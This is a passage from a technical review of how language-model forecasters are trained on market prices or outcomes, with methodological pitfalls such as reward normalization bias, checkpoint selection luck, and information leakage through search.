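Levy's attempts to train on outcomes failed, and the models ended up answering 50% to every question. He attributes this to noise, but those models also had different questions and looked up old Wikipedia pages instead of reading news summaries.

The training method also put outcome labels at a disadvantage. The model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.70 and the model answers 0.70 and 0.72. Under the Brier score, 0.72 scores 0.012 better if the event happens and 0.028 worse if it doesn't, so 0.70 does slightly better on average. But Levy's version divided each answer's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which made the gain and the loss equally large. Because 0.72 scores better 70% of the time, training pushes the forecast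 up. With a price label of 0.70, the answer 0.70 always scores better, so the division does no harm. Levy acknowledges in the note that leaving this step in weakened the results with outcome labels.

Other teams have trained on outcomes successfully. Lee and colleagues report that Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, improving its Brier score from 0.214 to 0.197, level with OpenAI's o1. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of one model trained with different scoring rules as rewards. On 965 held-out questions, every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original model.

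Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for evidence and make forecasts, using the outcomes of 2,113 Polymarket questions. They hid the market price from the model and tested it on 265 questions that resolved later. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but no better than always answering 50%. The market price scored 0.189.

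The questions were hard because the researchers left out any with a price below 10% or above 90%. Still, the result shows that a model can become better calibrated without becoming a useful forecaster. Xu and colleagues warn that outcome rewards may encourage models to forecast the base rate, which would also improve calibration.

When Afifi and colleagues gave models access to the price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Hiding the price worsened the leading commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the size of any improvement from training. A comparison between two training methods could therefore be badly wrong if one of the models had found the price.

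### Choosing a version by its provisional score

A developer who never trains on prices can still pass on the market's errors by using provisional scores to choose between prompts or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Suppose half the checkpoints forecast 0.03 for the 5-cent contracts, half forecast 0.05, and they are otherwise identical. The developer will choose one that forecasts 0.05 and so repeats the market's error.

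The best-scoring checkpoint's score will also be too good because of luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and each average score has an independent random error of 0.002, the best one will seem about 0.0037 better than it is. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which many questions depend on one event, such as the 2024 American election. An overconfident model can then top a ranking if it assumes the right winner.

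Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new questions from the same market removes the advantage it gained by luck, but the 5-cent contracts will still seem perfectly forecast. How much selection matters depends on how much the candidates differ. Levy used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better forecasting prompts, but the search barely changed the results.

### The same problem in weather forecasting

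Meteorologists face a similar problem when they check forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at a given time. Weather services produce analyses by combining observations with a recent forecast from their own model, so the reference partly reflects the model being scored.

In an invented example, a weather model forecasts 12 degrees and a reliable station measures 10. An analysis that weights them equally gives 11. Compared with the analysis, the forecast looks one degree too warm, when it is actually two degrees too warm. A second model that correctly forecast 10 looks one degree too cold, so the two models seem equally good. A third model, trained on many such analyses, would learn to forecast 11 and seem to have no error, and only a comparison with the station's reading would show that it is one degree too warm.

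Lee and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for events that have no market. A model would forecast the event again later, with more news, and the later forecast would serve as the training label for the earlier one. The label would improve as news arrived, but the model would also learn any mistake that the news didn't correct.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

The most direct check is to score the model on outcomes that the developer never used for training or selection. About 290 resolved contracts from the 5-cent group would be enough to detect the two-point error at two standard errors, if their outcomes are independent. The test questions should also resolve after all the training questions, as they did in Afifi and colleagues' test. Otherwise, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a model trained on who won an election has a strong clue about who won the primaries.

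Before outcomes are available, an evaluator can use a reference from a platform that wasn't used in training. If a model learned from Polymarket, and Kalshi prices Polymarket's 5-cent events at 3 cents, at least one platform is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same traders may use both platforms and make the same mistakes on each. Le found that prices on both platforms were too close to 50%, so comparing them could miss the error in this example.

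For tests on past questions, El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search with a fixed collection of web pages saved before the cutoff. They didn't test how well this works, and hindsight could still affect how a present-day search engine ranks the saved pages. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) similarly replays resolved market events as fixed sequences of historical information. Research tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models in its tests, but every model remained less accurate than the market prices at the time.

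Filtering live search results can remove too much. In an example from Afifi and colleagues, a model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected both pages the model tried to open, and the evidence the model cited was about Trump's first term and the 2024 campaign. The model answered 20%. The meeting didn't happen, so the forecast got a good Brier score of 0.04 despite being based on old news.
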